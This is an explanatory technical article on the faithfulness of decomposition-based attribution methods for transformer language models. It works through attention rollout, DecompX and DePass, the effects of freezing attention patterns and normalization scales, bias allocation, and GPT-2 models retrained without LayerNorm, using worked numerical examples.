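# Faithfulness of decomposition-based attribution for transformers

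## What a decomposition of a transformer's computation is

Decomposition-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For example, if a model continues the prompt "Audible.com is owned by" with "Amazon", it has given that word a high score, and these methods estimate how much of the score came from the word "Audible" or from one small piece of the network. They split the vectors inside the model into additive parts, carry each part through the layers, and measure its contribution to the final score. To keep the parts adding up, they treat several quantities as constants, although the model computes them anew for every prompt. An attribution is faithful if it agrees with how the model produced its output. Whether these methods achieve that depends on what the constants leave out and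 on which test of agreement is used.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. Every token position then carries a running vector, the residual stream, up through a stack of layers. A layer never overwrites this vector; it only adds to it. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $x_i^0$ for the token's initial vector. Unrolling the additions, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, gives

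$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{attn}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The final vector is the sum of everything the blocks wrote, which is why decomposition looks natural for transformers but not for most other networks.

A normalization step comes between the stream and each block. In RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, the block receives $\hat{x}_i = \gamma \odot x_i / \sigma(x_i)$, where $\gamma$ is a learned vector, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the normalization scale $\sigma(x_i)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x_i$. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so its scale is the standard deviation, and adds a learned constant. BERT, a 2018 model widely used for text classification, on which researchers developed most of the early methods, applies LayerNorm after each block instead of before it.

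An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each pair of positions a head computes an attention score, turns the scores into an attention pattern by softmax, and uses the pattern to average what it copies from the other positions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q\hat{x}_i)^{\top}(W_K\hat{x}_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,\hat{x}_j .$$

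Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, and in a generative model $j$ runs only over positions up to $i$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as two separable circuits. The QK circuit, formed by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what it copies from there. The paper also shows that the heads' outputs add, so each head can be treated as a separate contributor.

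The MLP is a set of neurons. Neuron $k$ computes a weighted sum of its input, called the pre-activation, $z_k = w_k \cdot \hat{x}_i$. It then applies a nonlinear function $g$ and adds $g(z_k)\,v_k$ to the stream, where $v_k$ is a fixed vector. Newer models are more complex. Llama 3 has gated MLPs, in which one weighted sum of the input multiplies another, and DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through only some of its many MLPs. After the last layer, the logit (the unnormalized score) of a candidate next token $y$ is $u_y \cdot \hat{x}_n^{L}$, where $n$ is the last position and $u_y$ is a learned vector for that token. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

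### Splitting a vector into components

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, define a decomposition in its general form. At some layer, one writes each position's vector as a sum of $M$ components,

$$x_i = \sum_{m=1}^{M} x_i[m],$$

and keeps the index $m$ the same across positions, so that component 4 means the same thing everywhere. What $m$ stands for is up to the analyst.

If the components are tokens, the whole vector at position $i$ is initially assigned to token $i$, and the other components there are zero. Attention then mixes components across positions, so after a few layers each of the $N$ positions holds $N$ vectors, one for each token in the prompt. The components can also be the output of each attention head or the contribution $g(z_k)v_k$ of each neuron. Another option is to split the vector into its projection on a direction of interest and the remainder. That direction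 typically comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses internal vectors to separate true statements from false ones.

The easiest decomposition needs no propagation. The final vector is a sum of block outputs, so we can define each output's contribution to the logit as its product with $u_y$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this direct logit attribution. It captures only what a head or neuron writes directly into the final vector. If a head in layer 9 reads the output of a head in layer 5, the layer 5 head's contribution does not include that indirect effect. Decompositions carry components through the intervening layers to include such effects.

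The linear steps require no decisions about how to treat the components. A matrix applied to a sum equals the sum of the matrix applied to each term, so $W_{OV}$, the residual additions and the final product with $u_y$ can all be applied to each component separately. The only exception is the biases, learned constants that some models add along the way and that belong to no component. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) adopts the convention of dividing each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of its dot product with each token's component. Dividing the biases barely changed the measured quality of the attributions in its tests, but without this step the shares no longer add up to the model's score.

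Softmax attention, normalization and the MLP's nonlinearity do not distribute over a sum, and small numbers are enough to see it.

Because softmax is nonlinear, the effects of separate components on an attention weight don't simply add. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and two components of the query each add 1 to the score of the first position, while the second position scores 0. Either component alone would raise the first position's weight from 0.50 to 0.73. Together they raise it to 0.88, whereas adding the two separate increases would give 0.96. The scores also depend on products of query components with key components, so no part of a score can be attributed to one component alone.

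Suppose normalization divides a vector by its length, and the vector is the sum of two components, $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The sum has length 5, so normalizing it gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. Dividing each component by its own length instead gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which add to $(1,1)$. The components add to the normalized vector only if each is divided by the length of the whole vector.

The ReLU nonlinearity outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If two components contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron's pre-activation, the neuron outputs 1. Applying ReLU to each component separately gives 3 and 0, which sum to 3.

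The usual way past softmax and normalization is freezing: run the model once on the prompt, record every $a_{ij}$ and every $\sigma(x_j)$, and from then on treat them as fixed numbers. The attention block then becomes linear, and component $m$ at position $i$ turns into

$$x_i[m] + \sum_{h}\sum_j a^{h}_{ij}\,W^{h}_{OV}\,\frac{\gamma\odot x_j[m]}{\sigma(x_j)} ,$$

with $h$ running over the heads. Freezing a neuron's output still leaves open who gets it, so the MLP needs a further rule. DecompX replaces the nonlinear function by a straight line through the origin, while DePass splits each neuron's output with a softmax over the components.

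### From attention rollout to whole vectors

Researchers did not start with vectors. They started with the attention pattern, because it is already a table of numbers saying which position draws on which. A pattern in layer 8, however, links positions whose vectors are by then mixtures of many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such links back to the input. Average the patterns of a layer's heads into one matrix $\bar{A}^{\ell}$, mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, and multiply up the layers:

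$$R^{\ell} = \left(\tfrac12 \bar{A}^{\ell} + \tfrac12 I\right)R^{\ell-1}.$$

The rollout entry for positions $i$ and $j$ adds up all paths from token $j$ to position $i$, each weighted by the product of the attention along it. On a small six-layer model trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, the final-layer rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each token, compared with 0.29 for the raw attention weights. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the correlation of rollout scores with input gradients was only 0.13, barely above the 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions. Rollout is still in use, sometimes with careful labelling. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), for example, uses "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not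 for how the model's internal vectors actually evolve.

Two of those assumptions soon proved wrong. Rollout treats a large attention weight as a large contribution, but a head adds the weight times a vector, and the vector may be tiny. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) instead measured the length of the product $a_{ij}W_{OV}x_j$ (plus a bias term in BERT's case). BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token [SEP], which had puzzled earlier analysts. The vectors multiplied by those weights were short, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length, so [SEP] contributed very little to the heads' output even though it received the most attention.

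Rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally also proved inaccurate. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) wrote the output of the whole attention block, including its residual connection and LayerNorm, as an exact sum of one vector per input position. They compared the length of the part that comes from other positions with that of the part that comes from the position itself. Other positions supplied about 19% on average in BERT-base and about 16% in RoBERTa-base, a similar model. The figure would be nearly 50% under rollout's formula and over 95% if judged by raw attention weights.

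These norm-based scores describe one layer at a time. In 2022 two groups combined them across layers by putting better matrices into rollout. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, added the layer's second LayerNorm and left out the MLP's own output, on the ground that its nonlinearity allows no linear split. For a BERT sentiment classifier, GlobEnc's token scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with gradient-based importance, compared with −0.24 for plain rollout. Using vector lengths with the residual connection gave 0.73, but including the first LayerNorm without the second lowered the correlation to −0.21. Modelling more of the network therefore doesn't guarantee a better account. These correlations also measure only agreement with gradient-based attribution, whose own reliability researchers dispute.

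The other method, ALTI, comes from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They objected to length as a measure, because it ignores where a vector points and because a few oversized dimensions dominate it. If $y_i$ is the block's output and $T_{ij}$ the part of it that comes from position $j$, ALTI scores the part by how close it lies to the whole,

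$$c_{ij} \propto \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. When they deleted the top-ranked tokens from inputs to a BERT sentiment classifier, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.317 on average with ALTI's ranking, 0.174 with GlobEnc's and 0.074 with rollout's.

Both methods still reduce each vector to a single number before the next layer, which discards information that the next layer uses. Suppose token A has contributed $(0,3)$ at some position and token B has contributed $(1,0)$. By length, A gets 75% of the credit. If the next head's OV circuit uses only the first coordinate, everything it copies comes from B, but rollout still gives A 75%. Lengths also have no sign, so they don't distinguish a token that lowered the answer's score from one that raised it, and two contributions that cancel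 each other both look important.

DecompX, in 2023, replaced the single numbers with whole component vectors and carried them through every layer, including the MLPs and the final classifier. This gives each token a signed share of each class score. On a sentence-pair task, it corrected an error in the older methods, which had marked words as important that mattered only for a class the model had not chosen. When Modarressi and colleagues masked the tokens that DecompX ranked highest, the predicted class's probability fell by 0.627 on average on the sentiment dataset SST-2, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.307 for GlobEnc. Keeping whole vectors does not account for all of that gap, since DecompX also includes the classifier, and removing the classifier hurt it more than removing the MLPs did. In a fairer comparison, they took the classifier out of DecompX and added the MLP to GlobEnc, and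 DecompX still performed better.

All of DecompX's tests were on BERT-type classifiers. DePass took the procedure to generative models, among them Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and opened it to heads, neurons and subspaces as well as tokens. (Its paper says "attention scores" for what is here the attention pattern, the weights after softmax.)

### Faithfulness and its tests

Nearly all of these papers describe their attributions as faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and distinguish it from a plausible explanation, which merely convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction.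 Human approval is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, and they recommend excluding it from the evaluation.

Nobody knows a model's true reasoning process, so researchers can't compare an explanation against it directly. They test for consequences of faithfulness instead, and Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests back to assumptions that researchers rarely state. The most important assumption for token scores is linearity, the idea that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg note that others have rightly questioned it. In "not good", for example, the contribution of "good" depends on "not". They also expected that strict faithfulness would never be found, and asked for measures of the degree of faithfulness.

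In work on decomposition the word covers three different checks.

- Completeness: do the components' shares sum exactly to the model's value?
- Agreement with ablation: does the ranking of components predict what happens when one removes them and runs the model again? Comprehensiveness is the loss of probability after removing the top-ranked parts, and sufficiency is how well the prediction survives when only those parts remain.
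- Agreement under perturbation: if one changes an internal vector, does the attribution predict the size and direction of the effect in the original model? The developers of attribution graphs, which trace learned features instead of tokens, rely on this check.

These can disagree even for the single ReLU neuron above, whose components contributed 3 and −2 and whose output was 1. A natural account gives the components shares of 3 and −2. This account is complete because the shares sum to the output. It also predicts the effects of small perturbations correctly, since raising the first contribution to 3.1 raises the output to 1.1. But removing the first component lowers the output by only 1, to zero, while removing the second raises it by 2. The first component therefore has the larger share, but the second has the larger effect when ablated. The account also fails for larger perturbations.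 The shares imply that cutting the first contribution from 3 to 1 would lower the output to −1, but a ReLU neuron's output cannot go below zero.

So a claim of faithfulness should state which test supports it. Hong and colleagues list "Faithfulness and Completeness" as one advantage of DePass and derive it from the fact that the components add up to the original vector, which establishes completeness. They report ablation evidence separately. On factual prompts like the one about Audible, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered Llama-2-13B's probability of the right answer substantially more than masking the tokens that gradient and attention methods ranked highest. The methods performed about equally on sufficiency.

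## Freezing attention patterns and normalization scales

DecompX and DePass freeze attention patterns and normalization scales, so their attributions omit a component's influence on those values, and that influence can be large.

### How a component passes through a head

Take one head, and suppose that the vector it receives at each position $j$ is already a sum of components, $\hat{x}_j=\sum_m \hat{x}_j[m]$. Putting this sum into the formula for the head's output and changing the order of summation gives

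$$\mathrm{head}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\sum_m \hat{x}_j[m]=\sum_m\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,\hat{x}_j[m]\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is component $m$ of the head's output at position $i$. If the rows of a matrix $\hat{X}[m]$ hold component $m$ at each position, then component $m$ of the output at all positions is $A\,\hat{X}[m]\,W_{OV}^{\top}$. The pattern $A$ mixes positions, the value-output matrix $W_{OV}$ transforms each vector, and both are the same for every component.

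For example, suppose a prompt has two tokens, A and B, and the model has two layers, each with a single head that copies vectors unchanged and no normalization or MLP. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so after layer 1 it holds 2A. At position 2, the layer 1 attention pattern is (0.75, 0.25), so the head adds 0.75A + 0.25B to B, giving 0.75A + 1.25B. If the layer 2 pattern at position 2 is (0.2, 0.8), the head adds 0.2 × 2A + 0.8 × (0.75A + 1.25B) = A + B, so position 2 then holds 1.75A + 2.25B. The decomposition stores 1.75A and 2.25B as separate vectors, and the product of each with $u_y$ is that token's share of the logit.

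Every step so far is exact, and the rearranged sum would hold for any set of weights $a_{ij}$. We introduce an approximation when we treat the bracket as the entire effect of component $m$ at this head. The model computed $a_{ij}$ from the full vectors, so any component may have influenced it.

Elhage and colleagues explained the reasoning behind this practice in 2021, calling it the "freezing attention patterns trick". They used a thought experiment to argue that studying the QK and OV circuits separately is principled. If a second run of the model has to use the attention patterns recorded in a first, its logits are a linear function of the tokens. Their models consisted only of attention blocks, and they set normalization and biases aside, so the attention patterns were the only source of nonlinearity.

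Freezing attention patterns divides the study of a head into what it copies, given its pattern, and why it has that pattern. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two steps and calls freezing attention patterns a standard approach. Its attribution graphs, like DecompX and DePass, explain what heads copy but not why the patterns arise. The 2021 paper explained both, since it also expanded the attention scores into contributions from tokens and earlier heads.

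The difference mattered even in a two-layer model, where an earlier head can influence a later one by changing what it copies, or by changing its queries and keys and so where it attends. To measure the influence through copying, Elhage and colleagues fixed all attention patterns at their recorded values and removed the paths that run through the OV circuits of two heads in succession. The model's prediction error hardly changed. They stressed that this test did not measure influence through queries and keys. The model mainly used its second layer through that influence, to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. A decomposition with frozen patterns would therefore leave out the more important interaction between heads in this model and keep only the influence through copying.

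### What the frozen pattern leaves out

Suppose a component changes a little. The values $V$, meaning the vectors that the head copies, change by $dV$, and the pattern changes by $dA$. By the product rule, the head's output $AV$ changes by

$$A\,dV+dA\,V.$$

Freezing keeps $A\,dV$ and drops $dA\,V$. Both are first-order effects, so halving the change halves each of them. Hong and colleagues write that DePass "eliminates second-order effects" by freezing, but the second-order term is the product $dA\,dV$, which is negligible for small changes with or without freezing.

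The derivative of the softmax gives the size of the dropped term. Fix the position $i$ that is attending, and choose a direction along which to read the head's output, such as the vector $u_y$ of a candidate token. Let $v_j$ be the number this direction reads from the vector copied from position $j$. The output is then a weighted average, $o=\sum_j a_j v_j$. When the score of position $l$ changes, the weight of position $j$ changes at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$ if $l=j$ and $-a_j a_l$ otherwise. Collecting terms gives

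$$do=\sum_j a_j\,dv_j+\sum_j a_j\,(v_j-o)\,ds_j .$$

The last sum is the covariance between the values and the score changes, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is positive when a component raises the scores of positions whose values lie above the head's current output, and negative when those values lie below it. A component can change the scores through the query at the attending position, the keys at the attended positions, or both: $ds_j=(dq\cdot k_j+q\cdot dk_j)/\sqrt{d_h}$.

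A covariance is zero when either quantity is constant. If a component shifts all of a query's scores equally, softmax cancels the shift and the attention pattern doesn't change. For example, a key bias $b_K$ in BERT or GPT-2 adds the same number, $q\cdot b_K/\sqrt{d_h}$, to every score for a query $q$, so it never affects where a head attends. A query component that has the same dot product with every key doesn't change the pattern either.

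The dropped term also vanishes if the attended positions hold the same value in the direction being read. If a head divides its attention between two mentions of a name and copies the same thing from both, a component that moves attention from one mention to the other does not change the output. But if the values at two positions support "Amazon" equally and "Google" unequally, freezing is accurate only for the "Amazon" logit.

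The attention pattern may also not depend on the component at all. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that attended mainly by position, for example to the current token or the one before it. The words in the prompt barely affect such a pattern, so freezing it makes a decomposition by words only slightly less faithful.

The term is also small, misleadingly, when nearly all the attention goes to one position, because $v_j-o$ is then close to zero at that position and $a_j$ is close to zero everywhere else. A slight change in the scores has almost no effect, but a component responsible for such a confident pattern may be indispensable. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that when a head attends confidently, the gradient on the key is small, so gradient-based attribution hides the token that caused the head to attend there.

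### Two components, one score and one value

A head with two source positions is enough to show how freezing affects credit. The attention scores are $\ln 3$ and 0, so the pattern is (0.75, 0.25). The values, read along some direction, are 4 and 0, so the output is 0.75 × 4 = 3. Component $k$ supplies all of the $\ln 3$ score, and component $u$ supplies all of the value of 4.

With the pattern frozen, $u$ gets 3 and $k$ gets 0. An alternative is to remove each component in turn and let the model recompute the pattern. Without $u$ there is nothing to copy, so the output drops by 3, to zero. Without $k$ both scores are 0 and attention divides evenly, so the output drops by 1, to 2, although $k$'s frozen share is 0.

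The removal effects add up to 4, more than the whole output, because one unit of the output depends on both components and is counted in both removals. Shapley values, from game theory, handle such overlaps by averaging each component's contribution over every order of adding the components. If $k$ comes first, it adds nothing, since there is no value to attend to, and $u$ then adds 3. If $u$ comes first, it adds 2, and $k$ then adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for $k$ and 2.5 for $u$.

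| Component | Share with frozen pattern | Drop when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ (value) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| $k$ (score) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Both the frozen shares and the Shapley values sum to 3, so completeness doesn't favor either. Freezing gives $u$ all of the unit that $k$ and $u$ produced together, while the Shapley rule splits it between them. Later methods that send credit through the attention scores use their own splitting rules. The figure of 1 for $k$ also depends on the choice to remove $k$ by setting its contribution to the score to zero. Replacing it with its value on another prompt could give a larger or smaller effect.

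When an attention pattern is confident, the effect of a small change in a score can greatly understate the effect of removing the component that supplies it. If $k$ supplies a score of $\ln 99$ instead of $\ln 3$, the pattern becomes (0.99, 0.01) and the output 3.96. By the covariance formula, a small change in the score now moves the output by only 0.99 × 0.04, or about 0.04 per unit of score, compared with 0.75 before. But removing $k$ still returns the head to an even split and cuts the output to 2, so its removal effect is now 1.96, almost half the total, while its frozen share is still 0.

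The share would be 0 even if $k$ reduced the output. If $k$ gives the score of $\ln 3$ to the position whose value is 0, the output is 1, and removing $k$ raises it to 2. A frozen decomposition does not distinguish between a component that draws attention toward the useful position and one that draws it away.

In a real head, one token often contributes to both the key and the value at its position, and freezing the attention pattern then captures only its contribution to the value. Freezing most understates the contribution of tokens that act through the query, because they help determine where the head attends, while the content it copies comes from other tokens. On some prompts, such as multiple-choice questions, the answer is determined by this effect through the query.

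The frozen shares still measure exactly how much of what each head copied came from each component, given where the head attended. If the network always used the recorded patterns, removing $u$ would lower the output by 3 and removing $k$ would change nothing. An experiment that holds the patterns fixed therefore cannot detect what freezing omits. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns at their recorded values when they perturb features in the original model. They acknowledge that these experiments are almost bound to confirm the direct effects of one feature on another, and that the informative test is whether the predicted indirect effects appear downstream.

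### Frozen normalization scales

Normalization gets the same treatment. For LayerNorm, DecompX uses a rule from the 2021 analysis of BERT by Kobayashi and colleagues, and turns component $m$ into

$$\gamma\odot\frac{x_i[m]-\mu(x_i[m])}{\sigma(x_i)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of a vector's entries. The subtraction needs no approximation, because the means of the components add up to the mean of the whole vector. Only the denominator causes trouble, because it comes from the full vector $x_i$. DePass applies the same rule to RMSNorm, without the mean, and multiplies each component by $\gamma/\sigma(x_i)$. Hong and colleagues describe this scaling as additive over the components. That is true once the factor is known, but computing the factor takes all the components together.

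If we leave out $\gamma$ and the factors that depend on the vector's width, normalization divides a vector by its length. The earlier vectors $a=(3,0)$ and $b=(0,4)$ sum to $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the first coordinate of their normalized sum is 3/5 = 0.6. With the scale frozen at 5, $a$ gets all of the 0.6, because $b$ is zero in that coordinate. But removing $b$ leaves $(3,0)$, which has length 3, and the first coordinate rises to 1. So $b$ gets a share of 0 even though its presence lowers the coordinate by 0.4. The Shapley values would be 0.8 for $a$ and −0.2 for $b$, if we count the output as zero when both are missing.

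Small changes give a similar result. The derivative of the normalized vector is

$$d\!\left(\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)=\frac{dx}{\lVert x\rVert}-\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\cdot\frac{x\cdot dx}{\lVert x\rVert^{2}},$$

and freezing drops the last term. That term is zero when the change is perpendicular to the vector, or when the direction being read is perpendicular to it. Otherwise it can be as large as the term that freezing keeps. If $b$ grows by 10%, the first coordinate falls from 0.600 to 0.563, where the frozen account predicts no change. If $a$ grows by 10%, the coordinate rises by 0.036, where the frozen account predicts 0.060. And if both grow by 10%, the normalized vector stays exactly the same, because normalization cancels any overall change of length.

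This last fact shows why decomposition methods freeze the scale. Suppose we defined each component's share as the true derivative, the rate at which the coordinate changes as the component grows. The shares would be 0.384 for $a$ and −0.384 for $b$. They sum to zero, and shares defined this way always will, because growing all the components together has no effect. Such shares describe small changes correctly but cannot add up to 0.6. Freezing the scale makes the shares add up to 0.6, but they then describe small changes incorrectly.

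The error from freezing the scale depends on the size of the component. If a component is perpendicular to the rest of the vector and has 10% of the total length, removing it shortens the vector by only about 0.5%, because squared lengths add. If the same kind of component has 90% of the total length, removing it shortens the vector by more than half, and everything else in the normalized vector grows by a factor of 2.3. A single neuron is usually a small part of the stream, but a whole subspace or a heavily used token may be a large part.

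Elhage and colleagues showed that the division by the normalization scale is the only nonlinear step in LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding the bias can all be folded into the neighbouring weights. They treated the division as a variable weight on each path through the network. Paths through different sets of layers are therefore hard to compare, because each set has its own scales.

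Models may also use the normalization scale to discard old information. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues report the same of their own 18-layer research model. They relay a conjecture that this happens because a layer can get rid of old information by writing new information at a larger size instead of subtracting the old. The larger write raises the normalization scale, which shrinks the influence of everything older. If the conjecture is right, later layers do to earlier ones what $b$ did to $a$. A frozen decomposition would give the old component a small share, but would not give the new component a negative share for reducing the old one's influence.

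Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that frozen scales cause a weakness in attribution graphs. When they perturbed a feature, the local replacement model predicted the direction of the effect on later layers much better than its size. This is consistent with the arithmetic of a single normalization step, because dividing a changed vector by the old scale gives it the wrong length but doesn't change its direction.

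### Biases

BERT has biases on each head's values, the attention block's output, every LayerNorm, and the MLPs. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so averaging the value bias over positions with those weights returns the same bias whatever the pattern. Modarressi and colleagues therefore merge it with the output bias into a single vector $b$ for the whole block. Biases on queries and keys affect only the attention scores, so the frozen pattern already includes their effect.

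Modarressi and colleagues use the name NoBias for leaving $b$ out, at the cost of completeness, and AbsDot for their rule of dividing it among the tokens. If $z[m]$ is token $m$'s component before the bias, the token receives the fraction

$$\omega_m=\frac{|\,b\cdot z[m]\,|}{\sum_{m'}|\,b\cdot z[m']\,|}$$

of $b$. For example, let $b=(1,0)$, and let two tokens have the components $(3,1)$ and $(-1,5)$. The products with $b$ are 3 and −1, the fractions are 0.75 and 0.25, and the components become $(3.75,1)$ and $(-0.75,5)$. Their sum is $(3,6)$, as it should be.

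Modarressi and colleagues reason that adding a bias most affects components that are long and point along it. They considered allocating the bias by angle alone, but then a token with a near-zero component, such as padding, could still receive a large share of it. They present AbsDot as a suitable choice among several, supported by preliminary tests.

Nothing in the model justifies any such division, because it adds the same bias whatever tokens the prompt contains. With every nonlinear step frozen, the logit is a sum of contributions from the tokens plus a constant that comes from the biases. Removing a token's component would remove its contribution but not the constant. The NoBias share therefore predicts the effect of removal in the frozen network exactly, while the AbsDot share does not, because it includes part of the constant. A separate component for the biases would make the components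 add up to the logit again without assigning the biases to any token. The Llama models on which Hong and colleagues ran most of their tests have no biases in these layers, so DePass has none to divide there.

Whether the biases are divided among the tokens or left out hardly affects how the tokens rank. On SST-2, DecompX's average drop in probability under masking was 0.627 with the biases and 0.635 without them. Leaving them out was also slightly better on two of the other three datasets and slightly worse on the third. The choice matters more to a person reading the scores. In an example that Modarressi and colleagues discuss, the words ranked the same either way, but dividing the biases moved the zero point and so changed which words appeared to count for the prediction and which against it. Without the biases, special tokens such as [SEP] also received outsized scores. The masking test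 could not detect this because it never masked special tokens.

### Models retrained without LayerNorm

Freezing the scale introduces no error in a model whose scale never varies. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, produced such models from all four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 family of generative models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, and continued training so the rest of the network could adapt. Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model irreparably, so they had to replace them one at a time, starting with those before the MLPs and ending with the one before the logits, and train for a while after each replacement.

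The fixed number is a cruder substitute than the frozen scale of a decomposition, which is correct for every position of the prompt under study. In GPT-2 Medium, for instance, the vector at the first position is several times longer than the others, so an average scale is badly wrong there. After retraining, the model had learned to keep its vectors at similar lengths, which LayerNorm had made unnecessary.

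The retrained models predicted text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large public collection of text, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. For scale, GPT-2 XL's loss was 2.37. Longer training did not close the gap. On the unfiltered collection, a very small number of sequences made the largest model extremely overconfident and pushed its average loss to 130.

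Baroni and colleagues used these models to check direct logit attribution, the simplest decomposition, which multiplies each head's output by $u_y$ and divides by the final normalization scale. They compared it with the head's true direct effect, which they measured by subtracting the head's output from the final vector, normalizing again with a freshly computed scale, and taking the difference in the correct token's logit. The layers between the head and the final vector were not recomputed, so the final scale was the only source of disagreement. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error in GPT-2 Small was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). A control model that had the same additional training but kept LayerNorm did no better, at 58%. Without LayerNorm the error was necessarily 0%, because the two calculations are the same when the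 divisor is fixed.

An error of 49% seems too large for a step that changes the scale so little, since a single head supplies only a small part of the final vector. The explanation is that the scale applies to everything else in the vector too. If $r$ is the final vector, $c$ the head's output, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ the scales with and without the head, then

$$\text{true effect}-\text{attribution}=\big(u_y\cdot(r-c)\big)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{1}{\sigma'}\right).$$

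Suppose the head adds 0.1 to a logit, the rest of the network adds 20, and removing the head shrinks the normalization scale by 0.5%. The network's other contribution then grows by about 0.1, which offsets the loss of the head's 0.1. The head's true direct effect is therefore about zero, although its attribution is 0.1.

The 49% may overstate the problem for some purposes, however. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, and much of the error could be of this kind. If a rival token's logit is 18, the same change of scale raises it by 0.09, so the gap between the two tokens changes by only 0.01. In this example, the error in attributing the difference between the two logits would be much smaller than the error in attributing a single logit, which is what Baroni and colleagues measured.

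Some neurons, on the other hand, work almost entirely through the scale. GPT-2's last MLP contains "confidence neurons", which have large weights but push all the logits by about the same amount. A decomposition with a frozen scale therefore shows only a uniform shift from these neurons. It misses their main effect, which is to lengthen the final vector. This raises the scale, moves the logits closer together and makes the model less certain. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium and in a version retrained without LayerNorm, and replaced each neuron's activity with its average. This increased the prediction error for all three neurons in the original model but had no effect in the retrained one.

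The retrained model was also more confident than the original. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues doubt that three silenced neurons account for all of these changes, and they advise caution in using retrained models as stand-ins for the originals. The retrained models do not compute everything as the originals do, so an exact attribution in a retrained model is exact only for that model.

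Normalization is also not the main obstacle when an estimate has to pass through many layers. Researchers often copy an internal vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching approximates this with less compute by predicting the change from the gradient, and practitioners had singled out LayerNorm as a source of its errors. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, using the residual stream before each layer, where the approximation is known to be poor. Removing LayerNorm didn't improve the approximation. Averaged over layers, the error was slightly larger than in the control model, by 0.026 on a normalized scale, and the difference varied by 0.082 from layer to layer. Attribution patching doesn't freeze anything, so this is only indirect evidence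 about frozen decompositions. But both methods replace the network with a linear one, and once LayerNorm is removed, the remaining nonlinear steps are the attention patterns and the MLPs.

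## Dividing an MLP's output among its inputs

DecompX and DePass must divide each MLP neuron's output among the components of its input, and freezing alone does not do this. Their rules differ, and for some inputs they assign credit of opposite sign. Attribution graphs avoid choosing a rule by replacing the MLP with a transcoder and stopping at each of its features.

### Why there is no unique division

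Let $p_m = w_k\cdot\hat{x}_i[m]$ be the amount that component $m$ adds to neuron $k$'s pre-activation $z$. Ignoring biases, these amounts sum to $z$, and the task is to divide the neuron's output $g(z)$ among the components.

If $g$ were linear, each component would get $g(p_m)$. For a nonlinear $g$, these separate outputs generally don't add up to $g(z)$. The difference arises only when the components are combined, and nothing in the model assigns it to any one of them.

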